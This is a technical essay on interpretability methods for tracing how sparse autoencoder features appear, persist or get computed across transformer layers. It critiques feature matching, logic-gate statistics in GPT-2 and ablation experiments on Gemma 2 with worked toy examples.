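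$$d_i \cdot \varepsilon^{(l+1)}$$

This amount didn't grow with the feature's activation, as it should have if the next SAE had merely failed to represent the feature. Balcells and colleagues conclude that the features no longer exist in the next layer, "possibly because they split or merge with other features".

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it measured only the error. The content may still be in the part of the residual stream that the next SAE reconstructs, spread over several features. Measuring $d_i \cdot x^{(l+1)}$, the total amount along the old direction, would cover both the reconstruction and the error.

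The choice of features also limits the result. Balcells and colleagues tested only features whose necessity was below 0.4 for every feature in the next layer, meaning they were active on less than 40% of each later feature's tokens. This excluded clean splits, because a broad feature that splits cleanly into narrow ones is active whenever one of the narrow ones is, but a narrow feature that merges with several others into a broad one can easily meet the condition. The test also left out many features that counted as disappeared under the other standard, a correlation below 0.95, so it can't confirm the high counts of disappearing features.

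The test also doesn't cover new features. That would require reversing it by projecting the *earlier* layer's error onto the later feature's direction. If the projection grows with the later feature's activation, the content was already in the stream and the earlier SAE missed it. Balcells and colleagues don't report this version, so many features that look new may have been present in the earlier layer's error, even if few features that seem to disappear end up in the later layer's error.

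### Rotated directions

The model can also keep some information but gradually change the direction that represents it. Features in adjacent layers still match, but the small changes in angle add up, so a feature can look new when it is compared directly with features from several layers earlier.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) says that existing methods for matching features are less accurate across many layers than between consecutive ones, where the SAEs learn from more similar vectors. A large change in a feature's direction within one layer could also make these methods miss a match between consecutive layers.

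Activation measures can reveal a rotation, but they would give the same result if a block had read one feature and written a different one. To help distinguish these cases, researchers can fit a linear map from the earlier layer's vectors to the later layer's, apply it to the earlier decoder directions and match again. If most features move together and the feature that looked new now has a match, rotation is the likely explanation. However, the map will also capture any linear translation that a block always makes from one feature to another, and whether the result counts as new is partly a matter of definition.

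### Did the model specialise, or did the dictionary split?

Balcells and colleagues found a feature in layer 2 of GPT-2 small that responds to the word "evidence" in court cases, scientific data and discussions of economic causes. A related feature in layer 4 responds to the word only in court cases. They found a similar pattern for "special", where a general feature in layer 5 leads to one in layer 7 for "Special" in the titles of law-enforcement officials. They say the later features appear to specialise, but they have no theory of how this happens.

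The model may really have computed a more specific feature for "evidence" in a legal context. Identifying that context requires information from other tokens, which only attention can bring. Balcells and colleagues took their vectors at the start of each layer, so the attention and MLP blocks of layers 2 and 3 lie between the two "evidence" features. Those blocks could have retrieved the legal context and used it to form the new feature.

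Alternatively, the vector at "evidence" may already contain a component for legal text by the start of layer 2, since two attention blocks have run by then. The layer-2 SAE could represent that component with a separate feature, while the layer-4 SAE has one feature for "evidence" in legal text. In that case, the model would have the same two pieces of information in both layers, and only the dictionary would have changed.

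The geometry suggests the difference is fairly small. Within each layer, features in the same group of related features had cosines of at least 0.75. If two such features consist of a shared "evidence" part and separate context parts, all at right angles to each other, a cosine of 0.75 means the shared part makes up 75% of each direction's squared length. A general feature that writes only the shared part would then have a cosine of 0.87 with the court feature. Decoder matching at a threshold of 0.7 would class the court feature as carried over, but a correlation threshold of 0.95 would class it as new.

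Training a probe on the vectors at the start of layer 2 to tell "evidence" in court reports from "evidence" in scientific papers could settle much of this, but Balcells and colleagues report no such experiment. If the probe failed there but succeeded at layer 4, the blocks in between must have brought in the context or made it readable. If it succeeded at layer 2, the general feature would just be a coarse description of what the model already represented. Even then, a later block might have combined the word and its context nonlinearly, which a probe for the context alone wouldn't detect.

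### The same-layer control

The simplest safeguard is to train two SAEs on the same layer with different seeds, match their features by the same rule used for SAEs from different layers, and count how many features still look new. If SAEs from neighbouring layers match as well as these two do, the features left unmatched between layers are not evidence that the model computed new features.

These match rates vary widely. At one end, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with 15 features on ORZ-7B, a reasoning model.

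| Model and source | Features per SAE | What counts as a match | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | One-to-one, cosine above 0.7 | 93.3% |
| GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | Best decoder cosine at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
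| Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose | 131,000 | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, Borobia and colleagues | 9,216 to 18,432 | Mutual nearest neighbours, decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 1.1% to 3.9% |

No figure in this table can serve as a general baseline, because the SAEs, rules and amounts of training all differ. Suppose the match rate is 75% in a control and 60% between two neighbouring layers. Then 40% of the features look new, but 25% would have looked new anyway, so the layer might explain only the other 15 percentage points. If the control rate were 42%, a match rate of 40% between layers would be almost no evidence of change, even though 60% of the features would look new.

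The seeds have to differ in both the comparison between layers and the control. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, and they think the success of Balagansky and colleagues' matching probably depends on this. The shared seed didn't keep the features in the same order, so its effect may be modest, but it could still have made the dictionaries more alike. If it did, the match rate from a control with different seeds would be too low for Gemma Scope, and real changes between layers could go unnoticed.

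Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU SAEs, the type Balcells and colleagues used, much more stable than TopK SAEs. In their most stable ReLU setting on GPT-2, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. Variation between seeds therefore weakens the GPT-2 counts less than the TopK figures suggest. But these stability results use a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7, and Balcells and colleagues give no same-layer match rate for their much stricter correlation threshold of 0.95. Without that rate, we can't tell how many of the features that look new at each layer would also look new when comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer.

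A high cosine in the control doesn't guarantee that two features do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass an output test, which compares the effects of editing each feature. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. A control from one layer may therefore be wrong for another, so each pair of layers needs its own control.

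With several SAEs per layer, one can also apply the control to individual features. A feature that recurs in nearly every SAE of the later layer but has no match in any SAE of the earlier one is a much better candidate for a new feature. If $d \cdot x^{(l)}$ is also close to zero on the tokens where the feature fires, its direction was absent from the stream and the layer must have written to that direction. Even then, the layer may have only rotated information that was already in the stream.

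## Computing a feature from other features

Suppose a feature passes every check so far: it recurs in SAEs trained with different seeds, the earlier residual stream contains nothing along its direction, and the MLP wrote all of it. We then know that the feature is new and which block produced it, but not what the MLP computed it from. The fourth premise is the assumption that the model computed it from its matched predecessors.

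### What an account of a computation contains

To explain how a model computed a feature, we have to identify the input features, the function that combines them, the block that applies it, and the token positions the inputs came from. In an invented example, the MLP in layer 6 writes a feature for Estonian politicians when the residual stream at that token contains a feature for politicians and a feature for Estonia that attention in layer 4 copied from the start of the sentence. If this explanation is right, replacing Estonia with Latvia at the start of the sentence should make the feature disappear. We couldn't predict that from knowing only that the MLP in layer 6 created the feature.

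Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, write the part of the account that concerns an MLP as a function from features to features. With one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, the function is essentially

$$f_s = E_{\text{out}} \circ \mathrm{MLP} \circ D_{\text{in}}$$

We can compute output features from input features by decoding the input features into a vector, running the model's own MLP on that vector, and encoding the result. To explain one output feature, we need to know which input features it depends on and how. Farnik and colleagues note that ordinary SAEs aren't designed to make this dependence simple, so an output feature with an obvious meaning may depend on a great many input features.

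Comparing the dictionaries from before and after an MLP leaves out the MLP itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that dictionary learning decomposes the activations on either side of a mechanism, "but not the mechanisms themselves". The weights and nonlinearities implement the mechanism, and finding out what they do takes further work.

### A layer with one neuron

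A very small layer makes the problem concrete. Let $A$, $B$, $D$ and $E$ be features of the stream before the layer, and let $C$ be a direction that the stream doesn't yet contain. All five directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each input feature has strength 0 or 1, and $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of $A$ and $B$. Attention does nothing, and the MLP has one neuron, which reads along $A + B$, has a bias of −1 and writes along $C$:

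$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)\; C$$

If only one of the two features is present, the neuron computes ReLU(0) and writes nothing. If both are present, it computes ReLU(1) and writes one unit of $C$, so $C$ means "A and B". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts with the same neuron, which it presents as the simplest way to compute a logical AND.

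Assume that the SAEs are ideal, with exactly one feature for each direction. The earlier dictionary then contains $A$, $B$, $D$ and $E$, the MLP dictionary contains only $C$, and the later dictionary contains all five. Matching the later features by decoder cosine gives these scores:

| Later feature | Best cosine in the earlier stream | Best cosine in the MLP output | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$, $D$ and $E$ | 1 | 0 | Carried over |
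| $C$ | 0 | 1 | Newborn |

Every label is correct. $C$ is new, and the MLP made it. But the scores don't connect $C$ with $A$ or $B$, because $A$, $B$, $D$ and $E$ all have a cosine of 0 with $C$. Choosing a predecessor for $C$ from the earlier stream would mean picking one of these four features at random.

Adding a second neuron that also reads along $A + B$, but with no bias, allows the layer to compute other functions:

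| $a$ | $b$ | AND: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | OR: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | XOR: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

XOR, or "exclusive or", means that exactly one of the two features is present. In all three versions the MLP writes only along $C$, so the decoder cosines don't change. They also stay the same if the neurons read $D$ and $E$ instead of $A$ and $B$. Four input features form six pairs, and each pair has three possible functions, so 18 different layers have the same table of cosines.

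The number of possible assignments grows quickly with more outputs. Suppose the layer computes the AND of all six pairs and writes each result along a separate direction, $C_1$ to $C_6$. There are 720 ways to assign the pairs to the directions, and all of them give the same decoder cosines. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit that a network whose parameters can be set to compute $N$ ANDs in any order needs on the order of $N \log N$ bits of parameters to specify that order. For 100 outputs, specifying the order alone takes about 525 bits, and the decoder cosines contain none of this information.

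One can find the inputs to the computation from the MLP's weights. The first neuron's input weights, $A + B$, have a dot product of 1 with $A$ and with $B$, and of 0 with $D$ and $E$. Decoder matching doesn't use these weights. It compares the directions that SAEs write at different places, but the inputs to a computation depend on the directions that the block reads. One can also find the inputs by feeding chosen vectors to the MLP and observing the output. The same review cites a proof that, under certain conditions, such queries are enough to recover the directions that a sum of neurons reads. An SAE, by contrast, usually receives only the vectors that the model produces when it processes text.

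### What ideal dictionaries hide

The imperfections of trained SAEs can help in this example. After the AND layer, the part of the stream along $A$, $B$ and $C$ is either zero, $A$, $B$ or $A + B + C$. An SAE trained to use few active features can represent $A + B + C$ with a single feature in that direction instead of three separate features. This feature has a cosine of 0.58 with each of $A$, $B$ and $C$, so a search would link it to $A$ or $B$ in the earlier stream. At a threshold of 0.5, it would count as processed rather than newborn.

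That link points to a real input, but only because $A$ and $B$ are still in the stream when $C$ appears. Suppose $D$ is also present whenever $A$ and $B$ both are, although the neuron ignores it. The merged feature would then lie along $A + B + C + D$, and its cosine with $D$ would be 0.5, the same as with $A$ and $B$. Merged features show which features occur together, and these may or may not include the ones the block read.

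If $A$ and $B$ always occur together, the earlier SAE's training objective does not reward representing them separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always co-occur. Assuming ideal dictionaries favours matching in most respects because it removes the errors that splitting, absorption and random seeds cause, but matching still fails to find the inputs.

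### When matching does find the input

A neuron can read and write along similar directions. If it reads $A$ and writes more of $A$, the best match for the later $A$ is the earlier $A$, which is also the neuron's input. Matching therefore works when a block strengthens an existing feature or shifts its direction slightly. Laptev and colleagues limit one of their claims in roughly this way, saying that flow graphs help identify potential circuits in which blocks add or remove features "in a mostly linear way".

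In the linear account, the direction of the gauge boson feature at layer 17 is roughly the sum of a particle-physics part from the earlier residual stream and a gauge-theory part from the MLP. This sum can correctly describe what the later vector consists of, but it doesn't explain why the MLP added the gauge-theory part on that token.

The flow graph couldn't explain it either. Its MLP features have no incoming links, so the graph doesn't show how the MLP transforms its input. Using the same method to search for predecessors of these features wouldn't help. In the small layer, for example, the MLP feature $C$ also has a cosine similarity of 0 with everything in the earlier stream.

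In the same paper, they describe the permutation matrix that Balagansky and colleagues use for matching as "in some sense similar" to the matrix that links the features of transcoders, sparse networks that imitate an MLP (a later section covers them). Their own matching replaces the permutation with the largest entries in a product of two decoder matrices. This product and the one for transcoders are

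$$W_{\text{dec}}^{(A)\top}\, W_{\text{dec}}^{(B)} \quad \text{for matching}, \qquad W_{\text{dec}}^{(A)\top}\, W_{\text{enc}}^{(B)\top} \quad \text{for transcoders}$$

where the superscripts $A$ and $B$ stand for two places in the model. The first multiplies write directions by write directions, and the second multiplies write directions by read directions. For a transcoder feature that copies the toy neuron, the entry for $A$ is 0 in the first matrix and 1 in the second. The matrices resemble each other only as far as features read and write along similar directions, which is the thing in question.

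### Neurons in real models

Many current models, including Gemma 2, use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the neuron's activation as

$$\sigma(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is close to 0 for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. If $w_{\text{gate}} = A$ and $w_{\text{up}} = B$, the activation is roughly $a \times b$, which is an AND without any bias.

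When the second factor is negative, the neuron writes in the opposite direction. According to the paper, a strongly active neuron responds mainly to $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when the second factor is positive and to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when it is negative. These two directions are nearly at right angles, so the paper treats each neuron as two features. The two features write in opposite directions but respond to almost unrelated inputs, so even in a single neuron, the output direction is a poor guide to the input direction.

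A model may not have a separate neuron for each combination. 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, far more than an MLP has neurons. Hänni and colleagues show how a layer can approximately compute the AND of every pair with far fewer neurons, as long as few features are present at once. Each neuron takes a random group of features as input and fires if at least two of them are present. The average activation of the neurons that take both $A$ and $B$ as input then indicates whether both are present.

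The average activation of three neurons can approximate "$A$ and $B$" if the neurons read the groups $\{A, B, D\}$, $\{A, B, E\}$ and $\{A, B, F\}$, each with a bias of −1. When $A$ and $B$ are present, all three neurons have an activation of 1. When $A$ and $D$ are present, only the first does, so the average is 1/3 instead of 0. This error shrinks with more neurons. No single neuron computes "$A$ and $B$", so an account of the function has to cover all of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes something similar in a small network trained to output the absolute value of each feature. Two neurons per feature would be enough for this, but after training, several features shared the same neurons.

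Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights approximately represents these ANDs. We can therefore find a combination of two features in a layer's neurons even when the model didn't learn to compute it. Such a combination would be a new feature in a weak sense, but the model might not use it.

The input features must also meet a stricter condition than being detectable by a probe. A probe can detect a feature if any gap, however small, separates the inputs that have it from those that don't. Even if two features are both detectable in this way, it may be impossible for an MLP to make their AND detectable. Finding information in the earlier residual stream with a probe is therefore good evidence that it isn't new, but weaker evidence that the next block could have computed something from it.

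### What attention reads

Attention has the same separation between reading and writing, and adds the choice of a source token. As McCormick (2025) explains, following Elhage and colleagues, a head carries out two largely independent computations. The query and key weights determine where the head looks. The value and output weights determine what it writes after looking there. Leaving out scaling and information about token positions, the output of one head at position $i$ is

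$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\big)$$

Consider a head at the word "city" in "Anna left Tallinn for Riga, and the city". Let $A$ now be the direction for Estonia, present at "Tallinn", and $B$ the direction for Latvia, present at "Riga". The matrix $W_{OV}$ turns $A$ into $C$ and $B$ into $D$. The query and key weights give a score of 5 to places that someone leaves and 0 to all other tokens. If the head can attend to ten tokens, "Tallinn" gets 94% of the attention, and the head writes mostly $C$ at "city".

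An ideal SAE for the attention output contains $C$, so the later feature $C$ has an attention score of 1. Its residual score is 0 because $W_{OV}$ changed the direction. Matching correctly assigns the feature to attention, but it finds neither Estonia nor the word "Tallinn". It also misses the two features that made the head attend to "Tallinn", one at "city" that queries for a place and one at "Tallinn" that marks it as a place of departure. These features affect only the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$, so the direction the head writes need not contain any information about them.

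If we change the query and key weights so that the head attends to destinations, it writes $D$ instead. Over a long text with many journeys in both directions, the original head and the changed head each write $C$ on some tokens and $D$ on others. Their output dictionaries and decoder cosines are therefore the same, even though the heads compute different things.

If $W_{OV}$ instead copies Estonia without changing its direction, matching would find the right content, since $A$ is in the earlier stream's dictionary. But the dictionary doesn't record token positions, so the link doesn't show which token the content came from.

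Activation measures don't solve this problem, because they compare features on the same token. The Estonia feature fires at "Tallinn" and $C$ fires at "city", so their necessity, sufficiency and Jaccard similarity can all be 0 even if attention always computes one from the other. To find the source, one would have to compare features at different positions and know which positions each head attended to.

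Choosing the source token is itself a computation. The attention score multiplies something at the current token by something at the source token, so it is high only if both are present, much like an AND across two positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds that high scores arise when features in the query and key align, and says the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Describing both parts of a head in terms of SAE features requires the head's weights. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attempts this for layer 13 of Gemma 2, starting from the decoder vectors of the layer-12 SAE.

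### The logic gates in GPT-2

Balcells and colleagues come closer to identifying the function that computes a feature from earlier ones. They looked for features in GPT-2 small with exactly two close predecessors, measured by either necessity or sufficiency. They interpret features with two such predecessors by necessity as approximate AND gates, and those with two by sufficiency as approximate OR gates. All the examples in their main table have scores of at least 0.999.

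| Gate | Two earlier features | Later feature |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Places and countries in the Baltic region; place names, especially Estonia, and people in legal matters | Estonia |
| AND | Sheep; the word "Lamb" with a certain prefix or suffix | Lamb |
| OR | Organisations with "Life" in their name; MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | The term "Life" |
| OR | Current status or ongoing actions; current states or occurrences | The word "currently" |

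The AND examples make sense as combinations. If one earlier feature fires for either Estonia or people in legal matters, and another fires for the Baltic region, the two together would single out Estonia. Balcells and colleagues argue that if each earlier feature is 99% necessary for the later one, then both together are 98% necessary. This is correct, but it shows only that both earlier features are almost always active when the later one is. An AND also requires the later feature to be active whenever both earlier ones are, which high necessity doesn't show.

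Suppose the first earlier feature is active on 1,000 tokens, the second on 600, and both on 200. The later feature is active on 50 of those 200.

| Earlier features active | Tokens | Tokens with the later feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 200 | 50 |
| Only one | 1,200 | 0 |

An AND gate would be active on all 200 tokens where both earlier features are active, but the later feature is active on only 50 of them, or 25%. Some third condition must account for the other 150. Necessity is 1 for both earlier features, as it would be for an AND gate. Sufficiency is low, at 0.05 and 0.08, but it would be low even for a perfect AND gate, at 0.20 and 0.33. Both measures compare only two features at a time, while calculating the 25% requires counting all three together.

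For the OR gates, by contrast, high sufficiency shows that the later feature is active whenever either earlier one is, but the later feature may also be active on many other tokens. If the earlier features are active on 60 and 40 tokens with no overlap, and the later feature is active on those 100 tokens and 300 others, both sufficiency scores are 1. Yet the two earlier features account for only a quarter of the later feature's activity. Other earlier features could be left out just because their sufficiency is 0.998 rather than 0.999.

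Rare features also make OR hard to tell from XOR, since the two differ only on tokens where both inputs are active. If two independent features are each active on one token in 2,000, each has a sufficiency of 0.9995 for their XOR, so the XOR would be classified as an OR gate.

Necessity also ignores how common a feature is, so a feature that is active on almost every token is almost perfectly necessary for every later feature. The 20% cut-off for counting a feature as active can hide exceptions too. If the Estonia feature fires below the cut-off on tokens where one of its supposed inputs is inactive, those tokens don't count against the gate.

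### Gates without a mechanism

The counts can match an AND gate perfectly even if the model doesn't compute one, for example when the features share a common cause. Suppose the residual stream contains a direction $T$ for the word "Estonia" itself, and a neuron reads only $T$ and writes the later feature. If "Estonia" is the only word that activates both earlier features, the counts will match an AND exactly, even though the neuron reads neither feature.

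A common cause is especially plausible in these examples because they come from the first layers, where features respond mostly to the current word. In this study, the layer-0 vectors are the embeddings, before any block has run, so features there can respond only to the token and its position. Neither of the layer-0 "Life" features can therefore recognise an organisation or a stadium, regardless of their descriptions.

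A more likely explanation is that the features depend on how "Life" is tokenized. GPT-2 has one token for "Life" after a space and another for "Life" directly after other characters, as in "MetLife" and "Half-Life". The two earlier features probably each respond to one of these tokens, and the layer-1 feature to both. If so, the OR is quite believable and more useful than the descriptions suggest, because the model would be merging two forms of the same word.

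Another AND example combines a layer-0 feature for redesigning or altering with one for construction and refurbishment into a layer-1 feature for the renovation of buildings. At layer 0, both features can be active simply because the token itself belongs to both groups, so the layer-1 feature could respond to a few words such as "renovation" without combining two ideas.

The SAE could also compute the gate itself, since its encoder has the same form as the toy neuron. Suppose a layer does nothing, so the stream contains the same $A$ and $B$ before and after it. When both are present, the later SAE can use one fewer active feature by representing them with a single feature whose encoder reads along $A + B$ with a bias of −1. That feature is active exactly when $A$ and $B$ are both present, so it would pass even the count of all three features, although only the SAE has computed the AND.

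Decoder directions help distinguish a feature that the SAE merged in this way from one that a block computed. The merged feature's decoder direction points along $A + B$, so it has a cosine of 0.71 with both $A$ and $B$ and lies in the plane they span. A computed feature's decoder direction may point along a new direction such as $C$. If most of the later feature's direction lies outside the plane, and the residual stream before the layer has no component along that part, a block must have written that part.

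Some gates may not combine anything. In another AND example, the inputs are "numerical values corresponding to episodes" and "references to specific episodes", and the output is episodes of a TV series. These features mean nearly the same thing, so they look more like one feature that persists under different labels than two features combining into a new one.

### Gates as hypotheses

These objections count against reading the links as mechanisms, but Balcells and colleagues don't claim that they are. They call the gates "quasi-boolean", and *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, their post about the work, presents the statistics as a way to estimate, with little computation, how many features are new or passed through. One can defend the gates on the same grounds, as hypotheses to test.

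The researchers scored about 6 billion pairs of features by running 10 million tokens through the model. Removing features to see what changes is much slower, because removing two at once could confuse their effects. Their removal experiment covered around 1,100 pairs for each similarity measure. A list of candidate pairs with understandable meanings is a sensible way to choose which ones to test by removal. When the researchers informally inspected the pairs, necessity and sufficiency gave clearer connections in meaning than Pearson correlation or Jaccard similarity did.

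The first tests of a candidate take little work. For an AND gate, one can count how often the later feature is inactive while both earlier ones are active, and for an OR gate, how often it is active when neither is. Another test is whether the later feature's direction lies in the plane of the earlier two. Testing the candidates that pass requires inputs that cover all four combinations in the table of gates, including any that are rare in ordinary text. For the Estonia gate, it would help to edit the stream so that only the Baltic feature is present, then only the other one, and see whether the later feature stays inactive both times.

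*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name, and found features related to the word "and". It traced how earlier parts of the model contributed to these features, then intervened to check how the features behaved and to rule out alternative explanations.

Testing can rule out wrong candidates, but it can't find inputs that the search missed. Decoder matching finds only inputs that resemble the output, and the GPT-2 statistics find only inputs that are active on the same token. Decoder matching therefore misses the inputs when a neuron turns two unrelated directions into a third, and both methods can miss an input when an attention head brings in a fact from an earlier sentence.

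## What removing a matched feature shows

If the model computes a later feature from an earlier one, removing the earlier feature should change the later one. In an ablation, researchers remove one feature's contribution from the model's vectors, run the rest of the model and measure the difference. Balcells et al. and Laptev et al. both tested their matches this way.

### Subtracting one feature

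One could encode the residual stream with the SAE, set the chosen feature to zero and pass the decoded vector on. But the decoded vector also lacks the reconstruction error, so a change downstream could come from the missing feature or from the missing error. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat the error as part of the model's computation and keep it in place. With feature $i$ set to zero and the error $\varepsilon$ added back, the edited vector is

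$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(x)\, d_j + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The rest of the SAE cancels out, and the edit subtracts a single vector from the stream.

The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, and removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. Suppose an activation vector has length 100, measured from the average activation, and the error accounts for 10% of its squared length. The error then has a length of about 32, so losing it would have a much larger effect than removing a feature with a strength of 5.

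Subtracting a feature may not remove all of its information, since other features and the reconstruction error may also contain some of it. Liu and Deng (2026) add in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that ablation tests what a feature writes and is the wrong test for what its encoder reads. Finding where a feature came from therefore requires removing its possible sources, and this tests only the sources someone has proposed.

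### Two tests on matched features

For each of four similarity measures, Balcells and colleagues sorted the feature pairs in GPT-2 small into ten bins. One bin, for example, held pairs with Pearson correlations from 0.1 to 0.2. They drew ten feature pairs from each bin for each of the 11 pairs of neighbouring layers. In each feature pair, they removed the earlier feature, added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back and recorded the absolute value of the average change in the later feature.

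The mean effect rose with similarity for all four measures, though least clearly for Jaccard similarity. Balcells and colleagues conclude that the measures are "at least weak indicators of the true causal effect". Because the effects are absolute values, they don't show whether removing a feature weakened or strengthened the later one. They are also in units of activation, and features differ widely in how strongly they activate, so pairs whose later feature activates strongly may dominate the averages.

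Removing one feature at a time can also make relevant features look irrelevant. If two earlier features can each activate the later one without the other, removing either of them alone changes nothing.

Laptev and colleagues ran their test on Gemma 2 2B. They took five random tokens from each of 35 web texts and sampled up to 25 active features per token at layers 6, 12 and 18, which gave 13,106 features out of a possible 13,125. For each feature, they looked for active matches in the earlier residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. They then subtracted the matches' contributions at that token and checked whether the later feature still fired. They also calculated the relative drop in its activation, which is 1 when the feature switches off completely.

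Removing the best match switched off the later feature much more often than removing a random one of the five most similar features. Matches in the residual stream had the most influence. When a feature had several active matches, removing one had less effect, and switching the feature off usually required removing all of them.

Even with no active match, the later feature was in many cases as likely to stay active as to switch off. Laptev and colleagues attribute this to "remaining causal dependencies that we miss with our method", and suggest that these could involve other features, blocks, layers or tokens. The experiment could not remove sources at other tokens, because the researchers edited only the token where the later feature fired.

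After removing an MLP match, Laptev and colleagues sometimes found that the later feature had gained an active match in the attention output. They call this sporadic behaviour. Editing the MLP's output can't change the attention output, which is computed earlier in the same layer, so numerical noise near a feature's threshold or an error in the procedure seems more likely than a real effect.

### How a removal can succeed when no block did anything

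Whether the later feature fires depends on its pre-activation $p$, the value its encoder computes before applying the threshold. Let $e$ be its encoder direction and $b$ its bias. Because the blocks only add to the stream,

$$p = e \cdot x^{(l)} + e \cdot a^{(l)} + e \cdot m^{(l)} + b$$

Removing a predecessor with strength $f$ and decoder direction $d$ from the earlier stream changes this by

$$\Delta p = -f\,(e \cdot d) + e \cdot \Delta a + e \cdot \Delta m$$

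where $\Delta a$ and $\Delta m$ are the changes in what attention and the MLP write. The first term doesn't involve the blocks at all.

Suppose the later feature has a pre-activation of 6 and a threshold of 4. Its predecessor has a strength of 5, and the overlap $e \cdot d$ is 0.8. Removing the predecessor lowers the pre-activation by 5 × 0.8 = 4, to 2, and the later feature switches off. This would happen even if neither block read the predecessor or wrote anything to the stream. The removal therefore confirms that the content was in the stream before the layer and stayed there, not that the layer computed it.

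The main results on Gemma could all arise this way. A random pick from the top five usually overlaps less with the later feature's encoder than the best match does. With an overlap of 0.3, removing a feature of strength 5 would leave the pre-activation at 4.5, and the later feature would keep firing. Decoder similarity should predict this overlap well in Gemma, because Liu and Deng found that the encoder and decoder directions of features in its SAEs are closely aligned.

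Addition also explains why every match must be removed to deactivate a feature. If the pre-activation is 9 and two matches contribute 3 each, removing either one leaves 6, which is still above the threshold, but removing both leaves 3, which is below it. If most of a feature's content passes through the layer unchanged, its residual match will have the most influence. Laptev and colleagues give nearly the same explanation, citing the residual stream's role as the main communication channel.

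They also removed the matches partially and found that the relative drop in activation grew nonlinearly, which they take as a sign that other causal pathways still carried information. The SAE's threshold alone can produce this nonlinearity. In the first example, removing 40% of the predecessor lowers the pre-activation to 4.4, a drop of 27%. Removing 50% lowers it to 4, which no longer exceeds the threshold, so the activation drops by 100%.

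None of this proves that the blocks did nothing in the experiment. It means that the success rates can't tell whether they did.

Removing an MLP match, by contrast, changes the later feature's pre-activation by exactly $-f\,(e \cdot d)$, because no block runs between the MLP's output and the stream after the layer. One can therefore calculate the change without running the model again. It measures how much the MLP feature contributed to the later feature on that token, but not why the MLP wrote that feature. The MLP test by Droste and colleagues appears to have the same form.

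The Gemma experiment's best evidence of computation comes from features with active matches in both the earlier stream and the MLP output. When Laptev and colleagues removed the residual match, the MLP match switched off about as often as the later feature did. Where it switched off, the MLP's output depended on the vector they subtracted from the earlier stream. But an MLP may also respond to an arbitrary disturbance of its input. Ruling this out would require subtracting unrelated vectors of the same length and finding that the MLP match usually stays active.

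### Following one route at a time

Within one layer, a change in the stream can reach a later feature at the same token directly, through attention, through the MLP, or through attention and then the MLP. A path-specific control opens some of these routes and closes the others. To test the direct route, researchers record both block outputs in a normal run and add them unchanged to the edited stream. To test the MLP route, they let only the MLP receive the edit:

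$$x_{\text{direct}} = x^{(l)} - f d + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}, \qquad x_{\text{MLP}} = x^{(l)} + a^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(x^{(l)} + a^{(l)} - f d\big)$$

The table applies both to a predecessor whose content persists and to one that the MLP reads to write the later feature. The numbers are again invented, and the later feature has a threshold of 4.

| Pre-activation of the later feature | Content persists | MLP computes the feature |
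|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 6 | 6 |
| Ordinary removal | 2 | 2 |
| Removal with block outputs fixed | 2 | 6 |
| Removal that reaches only the MLP | 6 | 2 |

Ordinary removal gives the same result for both, but the two controls tell them apart. Neither Balcells and colleagues nor Laptev and colleagues report such a control. A simpler version, which needs no extra runs, is to calculate the direct effect $f\,(e \cdot d)$ and subtract it from the measured drop in pre-activation. The remainder is the effect that came through the blocks.

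The control matters more when researchers choose candidate pairs by decoder cosine, because the pairs this search finds are likely to show a large direct effect whatever the blocks do. The search would rarely find a pair like the one in the table's last column.

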